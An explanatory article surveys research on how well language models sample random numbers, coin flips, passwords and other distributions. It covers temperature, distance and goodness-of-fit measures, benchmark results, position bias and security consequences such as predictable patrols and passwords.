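# How well language models generate, predict and coordinate on random choices

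## How a language model makes a choice, and how its randomness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train it on a vast body of writing, and it then assigns a probability to every small piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People sometimes ask them for an arbitrary choice, to break a tie or replace a coin flip. A simple example is the request "pick a random number from 1 to 100".

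That request can test three abilities. To test *drawing*, a researcher sends it many times, in a fresh conversation each time, and checks whether each number comes back about 1% of the time. The odds a request sets, whether equal as here or uneven (say 70% A and 30% B), are its target distribution. To test *self-prediction*, a researcher describes the request to the model in a different conversation and asks which number it would give. To test *matching*, a researcher gives the request to two copies of the model that cannot communicate and asks each to name the number the other will name.

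A model that always answers 42 fails completely at drawing random numbers, but it is trivial to predict, and two copies of it always match. When a model draws perfectly from a hundred numbers, no forecast, including the model's own, can be right more than one time in a hundred.

### From scores to an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit z_i, then

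p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the result. Suppose only three numbers have scores worth counting: 42 with a logit of 5, 37 with 3 and 73 with 2. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At 0.5 the share of 42 rises to 98%. At 2 it falls to 63%, and the others climb to 23% and 14%. Temperature 0 means, by convention, that the software always takes the top token. The ranking stays the same at every setting above zero, and no finite temperature makes unequal logits equal, so a higher temperature weakens a preference for 42 without removing it. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities as training left them, which is why Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, a set of 448 sampling problems, treat it as the natural default.

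Some models write 17 as a single token, and others write it as 1 followed by 7. When an answer takes more than one token, its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) also multiplies by the probability that the model stops right after the number. Otherwise, the probability of answering 1 would include every case where the model writes 1 as the first token of 17. Temperature acts at each step, so rescaling the final probability of 17 gives the wrong result.

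### Where chance comes in

The network's calculation involves no chance, so the same text yields the same logits. Chance enters only when software outside the network uses a random number generator to pick a token according to the probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes this sampling step as external to the model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) write in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that "decoding supplies the randomness, the model supplies a calibrated conditional". Decoding is the token-picking step, and the "conditional" is the set of probabilities given the prompt. A model can therefore give random answers without being random itself. To choose evenly among a hundred numbers, for example, it only has to give them nearly equal probabilities, and the software then picks one at random.

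Commercial models often give varying answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. On a busy server, the order depends on how many requests the machine is handling together, so other people's requests slightly change the logits. These changes matter mainly when two tokens are almost tied. Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, always taking the top token, and the two machines picked the same number in 117 of 125 cases. Nobody can set the odds of this variation, and it does little to spread answers over a hundred numbers.

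Many current models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before their final answer, which moves the random choice to an earlier point in the text. Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once the reasoning contains "let me go with 57", the probability of 57 at the answer is close to 1. Suppose a model settles on 37 while reasoning in half of all runs and on 73 in the other half. The probabilities at the answer would show near-certainty in every run, even though the answers split evenly across runs.

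For this reason, Gu and colleagues switched reasoning off before reading any logits. Ansari did the same with the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By default, the smallest of these models assigned a probability of 0.99965 to starting its reply with the marker that begins its reasoning, which left almost no probability for a digit.

Outsiders no longer have that option with some of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Documentation from LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists a similar limit for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which rejects any temperature except the default. Outsiders can still ask such a model repeatedly and count the answers.

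### Instances, base models and post-training

Each run of a model is an instance, or copy. Its context is the text it has received and written so far, and it has no memory of other runs. A person who has just said 42 will probably avoid it when asked for another random number, but a fresh instance cannot, because the earlier 42 isn't in its input. Two instances with the same prompt and settings have the same probabilities (apart from rounding) and draw from them independently.

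Training has two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, behave as an assistant and, in many cases, reason before answering. Post-training also shifts the model's probabilities, so comparing a base model with its post-trained version is one of the main ways to find out where a bias comes from.

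Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is difficult because the base model has not been trained to follow instructions. Given "give me a random number", it may continue with more text of the same sort. Ansari therefore gave base models a pattern to complete, consisting of two sample requests with the answers 4 and 9, then the real request with a blank for the answer. Jang and colleagues used three examples, to distinguish a model that cannot follow the instruction from one that cannot sample. The post-trained version receives the request in its usual chat format, so the two versions get different prompts. In a further run, Jang and colleagues removed that difference for two pairs of models by giving both versions the same three-example prompt.

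### Measuring the distance from random

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. How far this is from uniform depends on the measure.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model always answers A, each option is off by 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3. Ansari interprets it as the share of probability assigned to the wrong options. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Against a uniform target over N options, however, it cannot exceed 1 − 1/N. A coin that always lands heads scores 0.5, while a model that always answers 42 when choosing among 100 numbers scores 0.99, so raw scores from ranges of different sizes are not directly comparable.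 In the GPT-4o run, only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared. The other 85 should have had a probability of 0.01 each, so the distance is at least 0.85.

Small samples inflate this measure. A perfect generator asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100 would score about 0.27 on average, because 200 draws almost never produce each number exactly twice. Larger samples reduce the inflation. Ansari ran the same analysis on 200,000 draws from a cryptographic generator and got 0.0040. For the language models, Ansari computed each answer's probability from the logits and sampled only to check the calculation, drawing 5,000 answers from one model. This method requires access to the logits, and the models in that study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

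*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is −Σ p_i log p_i, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a uniform choice from 100 numbers has 6.64, and a fixed answer has 0. If a model asked for that uniform choice picks 42 with probability 78% and the other 99 numbers with equal probability, the entropy is about 2.2 bits, roughly a third of the target. Entropy doesn't depend on which options got the probability, so a model that returns 30% A and 70% B when the target is the reverse has the right entropy, 0.88 bits, but a total variation distance of 0.4.

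### What a test can show

Goodness-of-fit tests check whether a sample could plausibly have come from the target distribution. The usual one for discrete choices is the chi-square test, which squares the difference between each option's observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. In 200 calls, each of the 100 numbers is expected twice. GPT-4o returned 42 in 155 of the calls (77.5%), so 42 alone contributes 153² / 2, or about 11,700. Jang and colleagues report a total of 11,971, while a fair generator would typically score around 99.

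Continuous choices have no fixed list of options to count, so researchers use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It compares the share of answers at or below each value with the share expected under the target distribution, and takes the largest gap between the two. When asked for a random decimal between 0 and 1, GPT-4o gave no answer below 0.27 or above 0.76. A uniform generator would put 27% of its draws below 0.27, so the gap at that point is 0.27. The largest gap was 0.370.

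Both tests produce a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would, by luck, land at least as far from the target as the data did. For the 11,971 it is below 10^-300. The p-value is not the probability that the model is fair, and it is a poor guide to how unfair the model is, because it also depends heavily on the number of draws. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a hundred tosses will rarely reveal this small bias, but a million will give a p-value with dozens of zeros after the decimal point. A high p-value may only mean that there were too few draws. Both tests also ignore order, so a model that repeatedly counted from 1 to 100 would get a perfect chi-square score of zero.

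Abaskohi and colleagues turned the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test into a benchmark score. For each problem, they compare 100 answers from a model with 10,000 draws from the true distribution, and the model passes if the p-value is at least 0.0001. This threshold is lenient, since by the standard large-sample formula a model can pass with a maximum gap of about 0.22 between the two cumulative distributions. No model they tested passed on more than 40% of the problems. Collecting more answers per problem would make the test stricter, so scores could fall even if the models stayed the same.

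### The chance that two copies agree

Let two instances draw independently from the same distribution. Both give option *i* with probability p_i × p_i. They agree if this happens for any option, so

match probability = Σ p_i²

If two independent choices are uniform over 100 numbers, they match with probability 100 × (1/100)², or 1%. For a model that returns 42 in 78% of calls, the match probability is at least 0.78², or about 61%, from matches on 42 alone. The chi-square statistic also depends on squared counts, so it provides a check. GPT-4o's value of 11,971 implies a match probability of 61%, so nearly all of the matches come from 42.

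The table applies the measures to four distributions over the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Distribution | Distance from uniform | Entropy (bits) | Best single guess is right | Two copies match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 6.64 | 1% | 1% |
| 42 in 78%, the rest spread evenly | 0.77 | 2.2 | 78% | 61% |
| 37 and 73, half each | 0.98 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Always 42 | 0.99 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Bias makes a model a worse source of random numbers, but it also makes the model's answers easier to predict and match. These three effects are not always equally strong. The model with two favourites is almost as far from uniform as the one that always answers 42, but two copies of it give the same answer only half the time.

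Predicting an answer is also easier than matching one by luck. In the second row, anyone who always guesses 42 is right 78% of the time, while two independent draws agree 61% of the time, because both have to land on 42. Neither figure is evidence of special ability, since an outsider with a tally of past answers could be right 78% of the time, and copies of the model will agree 61% of the time without trying to match.

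The formula also assumes that both copies draw from the same distribution. If their prompts differ, the chance of a match becomes Σ p_i q_i, where p_i and q_i are the two copies' probabilities of giving answer i. This chance is zero if, for example, one copy always answers 42 and the other always answers 37. Copies that are asked to match don't have to choose at random. If both pick the option that stands out most, called the focal point, they can agree far more often than 61% of the time.

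## What models answer when asked for a random choice

In 2023 Hopkins, Renda and Carbin asked language models for random numbers and found that the answers were not uniform. The models also could not reproduce other distributions on request. In 2024 Van Koevering and Kleinberg reported that language models' coin flips were biased. The models in both studies are long out of date, but most newer models that researchers have tested fail in much the same way.

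### Favourite answers

GPT-4o's habit of answering 42 is part of a wider tendency to favor certain answers. Jang and colleagues made 200 separate calls in each of five formats. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of calls and never used six of the ten numbers. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time, and 47% of its random letters were G. Its random decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for uniform draws.

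When the prompt rules out a model's most common answer, another answer usually becomes dominant. With 42 ruled out, GPT-4o never gave 42, but it gave 37 in 52% of calls, so two copies would still agree at least 27% of the time. With 7 ruled out, it gave 3 in 71% of calls. Its choices of letter were more varied. With G ruled out, the most common letter was K at 15.5%, and 22 of the 25 permitted letters appeared at least once.

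GPT-4o dates from 2024, which is old for this field, so the replication on five other models matters more. Jang and colleagues again asked for a number from 1 to 100, with 200 calls per model. A fair generator would return about 87 different numbers in 200 calls.

| Model | Most common answer | Share of calls | Different numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 73 | 11% | 59 |
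| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly the least predictable of the six, though its top answer still comes up eleven times as often as it should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are newer than GPT-4o, but their answers are more concentrated, so newer models are not consistently better at choosing randomly.

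*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these experiments. On 1 September 2026, Żatuchin asked six models for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each. There are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so the chance of a repeat among 200 random tickets is about 1 in 700. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced only 8 different tickets, and 101 of its 200 answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 36 different tickets. Grok 4.5, from xAI, was the most varied, with 93, but its most common ticket still made up 22.5% of its answers.

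Żatuchin did not check whether the companies' servers were caching answers and resending them when the same prompt arrived, which would by itself create repeats. But caching is a poor explanation for why Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which run on different companies' servers, had the same most common ticket: 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48.

Favourites also change with the wording of the prompt. Grok's top ticket made up 8% of its answers to a plain request for random numbers and 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery. GPT-5.6 Luna did not include 42 in any of its 200 tickets. The language of the prompt can matter even more. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with whole numbers from −10 to 10. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was nearly uniform when asked in English and collapsed completely when asked in Chinese.

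The clearest exception to the general failure is in the same work, where most models were close to uniform when they made up four-digit PINs, perhaps because there are 10,000 to choose from. But a large set of options doesn't guarantee this, since their lottery tickets were not close to uniform even though there are over a thousand times as many possible tickets as PINs.

### How this compares with people

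Many models share some biases even when their favourite numbers differ. Ansari found that post-trained models almost never return either end of a range, and that multiples of ten get at most about 12% of the probability they would get under a uniform choice. For the range 1 to 100, odd numbers typically get about twice the probability of even numbers, and this holds when multiples of 5 and each model's top answer are excluded. For the range 1 to 10, the top answer was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format.

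Seven is the human favourite too. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari uses for comparison, asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this and three earlier studies, 28% of the 1,770 answers were 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous. Numbers at the ends of the range seem too obvious, as do even numbers, multiples of 3 and the midpoint, 5, which leaves 7. The models fit this account only partly. They avoid the ends and, in the largest range, lean towards odd numbers, but they hardly avoid the midpoint, and the theory doesn't explain why they avoid round numbers.

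The bigger difference is that GPT-4o favors 7 much more strongly than people do. The 28% comes from many people who each answered once, while GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of calls for a nearly identical range. People's pooled answers are not very random, but they are far more random than GPT-4o's answers across repeated calls.

### The order of the options

When the options are words, their position in the list can matter more than their meaning. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick evenly from the set {left, right, up, down, fire}, and the models picked "up" most often. When the order was changed to {up, down, left, right, fire}, the models tended to pick "left" and "right". "Up" was third in the original list, and "left" and "right" were third and fourth in the new one, so the models seem to have been choosing from the middle of the list.

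Other models favour options listed earlier. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked models to choose between the two words in each of eleven pairs with equal probability, and tracked one word from each pair in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the tracked word in 75.5% of calls when it came first and in 62.6% when it came second. The words' meaning also affected the choice. Gemini leaned towards "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "moon". Position affected Qwen 3's choices more than meaning did in every pair except the one containing "day".

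Position bias affects quizzes written with a model. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, and told them to place the correct answer evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, put it at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. A student who knew no medicine could pass many of the GPT-OSS quizzes by always choosing C. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8% of questions and at D in 5.5%.

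### When the request sets uneven odds

In their main experiment, Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability *p* and "0" otherwise, making 100 calls at each value of *p* they tested. The share of ones should have risen steadily with *p*, but it stayed near zero until *p* reached 50% and then jumped to nearly 100%. At 45%, only 2% of the answers were ones. Seven other models showed the same jump, and setting Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect.

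The size of the error therefore depends on the request. If the model never gives a one, the total variation distance is 0.05 when the target is 5% ones and 0.49 when the target is 49%. The step also overrides the word biases. "Sun" in first position was Gemini's strongest combination at equal odds, but when Yang and Zhang lowered its requested probability to 49%, the model never picked it.

A model would behave this way if it treated the request as a question with one correct answer, since the likelier option is always the best single guess. Jang and colleagues reached a similar interpretation after testing GPT-4o with swapped probabilities. When they asked for A with probability 70% and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the odds, it answered B in all 200. The probabilities clearly affected GPT-4o's output, but only by determining which option it gave every time.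 In another test, they asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. The model never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it also never gave 5.

Not every model shows this step. In the same 70/30 test, GPT-5.4 gave the likelier option in 77% of calls and Llama 3.3 70B gave it in 83%. GPT-5.4 missed by much more on other targets. When it had to pick evenly from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 46% of its answers.

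The problem persisted in more realistic tasks. Yang and Zhang described a fragment of genetic sequence that matched two genes equally well. Gene A already had 1,000 matches and gene B had 1,500, so over many such fragments a model should choose A 40% of the time. All five models they tested worked out the 40% figure in their reasoning but almost never chose A.

### Strict tests and the patrol agent

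Gu and colleagues collected answers from separate calls to Gemini and Qwen3 models and tested them against three distributions: uniform digits from 0 to 9, uniform decimals between 0 and 1, and a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A p-value above 0.05 counted as a pass. Gemini 3.0 Pro failed all three tests, with p-values below 10^-300 for the digits, about 4 × 10^-103 for the decimals and about 2 × 10^-42 for the normal distribution. Jang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model, also failed at simple uniform choices. Among the models Gu and colleagues tested, larger ones did not consistently do better than smaller ones. Qwen3 did worse with its reasoning turned off, answering 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

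To measure how much harm such a bias can do, Gu and colleagues built a security game. A model plays a patrol agent that chooses one of four servers to inspect. An attacker who has observed the agent's habits then attacks one server, and the attack fails only if the agent is inspecting that server. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit it. They ran the game in 1,024 independent calls.

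Let p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D be the probabilities that the agent inspects each server. An attack on server *i* succeeds with probability 1 − p_i, so the attacker's best target is the server that the agent inspects least often:

attacker's success rate = 1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4. The attacker can therefore succeed at least 75% of the time, whatever the agent does. The agent can hold the attacker to exactly 75% only by inspecting all four servers with equal probability, because inspecting one server more often means inspecting another less often.

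The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one of three Gemini models and 99.9% of the time against the other two. The least inspected server therefore received 3.4% of the inspections in the first case and 0.1% in the others, which is about one call in the whole experiment, whereas a perfectly random patrol would stop a quarter of attacks on that server. The attacker would not need to watch the real agent for long, because anyone with access to the same model and prompt could run it a thousand times and count how often it inspects each server.

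### Why a higher temperature does so little

Raising the temperature did not make Qwen3 models' answers match the requested distributions. Gu and colleagues varied it from 0 to 2, along with two settings that cut off unlikely tokens. The p-values stayed near zero for uniform targets, and the highest for a bell curve was 7 × 10^-8, at a temperature of 1.8. When they raised the temperature as high as 10, the models still failed and also began to put their answers in the wrong format or produce absurdly large numbers.

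The cause is the large gap between the logits, which was 14.75 when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At temperature 1, B would come up about once in 2.5 million calls. A ratio of 70 to 30 requires a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be 14.75 / 0.85, or about 17, but OpenAI's limit was 2. The gap was only 6.5 when the prompt did not mention any odds, so asking for a mix made the answers more lopsided.

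Abaskohi and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped. On their benchmark, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B passed about 5% of problems at a temperature of 0.1 and nearly 40% at 1.2. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' results because their test is much stricter. With around a thousand draws and a significance threshold of 0.05, their test for continuous distributions rejects a largest gap of more than about 0.04, while Abaskohi and colleagues' test allows about 0.22. A higher temperature can therefore bring a model close enough to the target to pass the lenient test but not the strict one. Gu and colleagues also noticed that the histograms moved somewhat closer to the target as the temperature rose.

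### Scores across many distributions

Two benchmarks extend these tests to a wide range of distributions. Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models to sample from 15 standard distributions, from a weighted coin to ones with very long tails. They collected 1,000 values in a single response and another 1,000 through independent requests for one value each. A model passed if its p-value was above 0.01.

When values were generated in batches, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%) and the best passed 40%. With independent requests, ten of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the weighted coin. The simplest continuous target was decimals between 0 and 1, where error was measured as the average distance the model's values would have to move to match the target. This distance rose from about 0.01 in the better batches to about 0.15 with independent requests, which is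 more than half the 0.25 that a model would score by always answering 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues also had six models write descriptions of people in coats for an image generator, using a prompt that gave separate targets for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green when it was supposed to use seven colours equally. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%, and Llama 4 Scout made 97% of its people female. Heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but no model got above 6 cm. A collection of pictures made from these descriptions would be badly unbalanced.

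Problems in the other benchmark, Abaskohi and colleagues' UnpredictaBench, often don't name the distribution. One may describe six machine parts, each with its own small chance of failure, and ask how many fail in one inspection. Another may show a short program that involves chance and ask for a possible output, or ask for a shuffled list. The main score, KS@100, is the percentage of problems that a model passes when it gives 100 answers to each. Abaskohi and colleagues also calculated the score for smaller samples, with reasoning turned off.

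| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers (KS@100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 74% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 68% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 87% | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 34% | 5% |

The fall from left to right occurs because answers that are plausible one at a time can be implausible as a set. If a model always answers with the median of the target distribution, each answer is entirely plausible, and the test needs nearly twenty of them to reject the model with any confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes close to this pattern. Almost any two of its answers look plausible together, but a hundred of them rarely do. A person who asks a chatbot for one random number will therefore never notice a problem.

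The ranking is harder to explain, because Qwen3.5 2B, which is small enough for a home computer, beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also scores lower than GPT-4o here, although it spread its numbers from 1 to 100 far more widely in Jang and colleagues' test. A model can evidently vary its answers to a famous question without being accurate on unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling problems, while Qwen3.5 2B passed 37%. This is especially striking because the lists had at most five items and the score depended only on which item the model put first. Turning reasoning on helped only a little. Nemotron gained one percentage point on the text and code problems, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained three and a half.

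The pass rates of the two benchmarks are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues' test for continuous distributions uses 1,000 draws on each side and a threshold of 0.01, so it rejects a gap of about 0.07. A model could therefore do fairly well on UnpredictaBench and still fail almost everything on Zhao and colleagues' benchmark.

### Many draws in one response

Zhao and colleagues' batches did better than their independent requests because, within a batch, the model has the earlier draws in its input and can fill in whatever is missing so far. This improves the totals but makes the draws dependent on each other and, in some ways, easier to predict.

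Yang and Zhang asked models for two picks in one response, each to be "1" with a probability of 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave 0 for the first pick, as it does when asked for only one, and 1 for the second. Overall, 50% of its picks were 1, close to the requested 49%. But a fair process would produce each of the four possible pairs about a quarter of the time, and nearly all of Gemini's responses were 0 followed by 1. In four other models, the second pick offset the first in the same way.

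With ten picks the average came closer still to the target, but the responses varied too little. If each pick is 1 with a probability of 15%, about 35% of responses should contain exactly one 1, 20% should contain none and 18% should contain three or more. Most of the models that Yang and Zhang tested gave exactly one 1 far more than 35% of the time, while Qwen 3 gave no 1s in 98.8% of responses. Keeping only the last pick did not solve the problem, because the ninth and tenth picks were still clearly biased.

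Over-alternation shows up in longer lists. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out 20 coin flips at a time. The correlation between neighbouring flips was −0.49, which means that about three quarters of the flips differed from the one before, compared with half in a fair sequence. People who make up coin flips also switch sides too often, because long runs look wrong to them. But ten lists that GPT-4o generated separately had virtually the same order, which would not happen with a group of people. Anyone who had seen one of the lists could have predicted most of the others.

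Gu and colleagues studied how a model answers when each call's prompt includes its earlier answers. When the prompt included all of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose fairly evenly among the digits 0 to 9. It tended to avoid digits it had used recently, an effect detectable up to about ten draws back. When the prompt included only the last answer, the model did much worse. It switched back and forth between low digits (1 and 2) and 7, so each answer was a strong clue to the next.

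When asked for 1,024 values in a single response, Gemini sometimes repeated a pattern every ten values. In ten fair draws from ten digits, the chance that all ten are different is about 1 in 2,800. A list that keeps repeating the same ordering of all ten digits contains each digit equally often, but anyone who has seen one cycle can predict the rest. Models also struggled to write the right number of values, and the first value or two of each batch did not follow the target distribution, much as with single requests. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 for longer and longer batches, the match to the target distribution improved at first, then got steadily worse beyond about 1,000 values.

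### Passwords

A password is a series of random choices meant to be unpredictable. *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier, February 2026) discusses the problem, and the most detailed evidence comes from *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular. Its researchers sent the request "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 fresh conversations. They got 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

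Popular strength meters rated a password like that one, with 16 characters including capitals, digits and symbols, at around 100 bits of entropy. That estimate holds only if the characters are random, and Claude's were far from random. More than half of its 50 passwords began with G, and none contained the same character twice. A 16-character password drawn at random from a set of 70 characters has only about a 16% chance of containing no repeats, so 50 in a row is practically impossible. Models also avoid repeats in lists of numbers, and Irregular gives the same explanation for the passwords, that repeats look less random.

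The other models' passwords tended to start with different letters. Of the 50 passwords that Irregular listed for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 44 began with "v", and 25 of those continued with "Q". Of the 50 from Gemini 3 Flash, 41 began with "K" or "k".

Irregular used the frequencies of the characters at each position to estimate that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 for truly random ones of that length. For GPT-5.2, it could read some of the token probabilities directly, and it estimated about 20 bits for a 20-character password, compared with more than 120 for a truly random one. Twenty bits correspond to about a million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds if it has a copy of the encrypted password and the encryption is simple.

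Even these estimates overstate password security in cases like Claude's, because entropy averages over all possible passwords, while an attacker tries the most likely one first. Guessing the most common password would have opened 18 of the 50 accounts. This run used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, the most common password still came up in two of ten attempts, and at 0 it came up in all ten.

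Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, often need passwords, even though few people may ask a chatbot for one. The agents can call a secure generator with a single command, but whether they do depends on small details. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually used the generator when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but tended to make one up when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents also made up a password when the user asked them to set up a database and never mentioned passwords, so the user might not know there was one to check. Irregular searched public code on GitHub for fragments typical of particular models, such as `K7#mP9` for two Claude models and `k9#vL` for Gemini 3, and found dozens of matches. Attackers can run the same search, and can also build a list of likely passwords by asking each model for one a few thousand times.

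## Why models describe a distribution better than they sample from it

The models that matched genetic fragments to genes calculated that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but almost never chose it. They could describe the distribution but not sample from it. Describing a distribution means stating its probabilities or judging whether data could have come from it.

### Ten prompts for the same five targets

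Jang and colleagues measured the gap by giving GPT-4o ten kinds of prompt. They used five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and two non-uniform choices from 1 to 5. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target, and the other two asked for the whole distribution at once.

| Prompt | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|
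| One draw, no extra help | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's own skewed results | 0.47 |
| One draw, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One draw, with the skewed results described in the third person | 0.50 |
| One draw, with the bias named and an instruction to counteract it | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 examples that match the target | 0.50 |
| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
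| One draw, using a written-out sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

Some one-draw prompts reduced the error on one target but increased it on another. Naming the bias, for example, cut the error on the 70/30 choice from 0.30 to 0.125 but increased it on both uneven choices among the numbers 1 to 5.

The sampling algorithm failed because it needed a random number, which GPT-4o could not produce. The model had to give each option a range between 0 and 1, write down a random number in that interval, and return the option whose range contained the number. For the 70/30 choice, A covers everything up to 0.7. GPT-4o's numbers averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so it followed the algorithm correctly and returned A every time. On one of the uneven choices from 1 to 5, GPT-4o also failed to follow the algorithm, and its answer matched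 its own number in only 20% of calls.

For the last prompt, GPT-4o wrote down the probabilities and ordinary software drew 200 samples from them. With so few samples, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.06 when choosing uniformly from 1 to 5, so most of the remaining 0.03 is probably due to chance.

These prompts stated the target, however, so GPT-4o could describe it by copying. Survey questions are a harder test because the model has to supply the numbers. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answers from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, with traits such as age, income and party loyalty specified for each, and the researchers pooled the answers. In the other, they asked GPT-4o in a single call what share of the population would give each answer. The pooled answers differed from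 Pew's results by 0.46 on average, and the direct estimates by 0.22. Using the profiles of Pew's actual respondents did not help.

Lack of knowledge about the distribution doesn't explain the poor samples. GPT-4o's errors in describing the distribution for a question were almost uncorrelated with its errors in sampling from it (correlation 0.008). Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst, they were more accurate than its samples.

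### Why a list counts as a description

When GPT-4o listed 20 draws, it wrote out the right proportions instead of making 20 separate draws. As with the coin flips, it wrote its lists in nearly the same order every time, for all five targets. A list of one item was as bad as a single draw. For the even choice from 1 to 5, the distance from the target was 0.60 with one item, 0.24 with two and zero with five. The five newer models that Jang and colleagues tested also did well with lists, never missing by more than 0.05. With single draws, they missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases.

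In *D-Models and E-Models*, Jia Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models for long lists of digits in which 4 should make up 20% and each of the other digits from 1 to 9 should make up 10%. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, one token usually had over 90% of the probability at each step. The probabilities at a typical step were about 0.78 away from the target, but the finished lists were only about 0.11 away. For GPT-4o, the distance per step was smaller, at about 0.48. A list can therefore have roughly the right proportions even when the model was nearly certain to pick one particular digit at almost every step.

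### Recognising data

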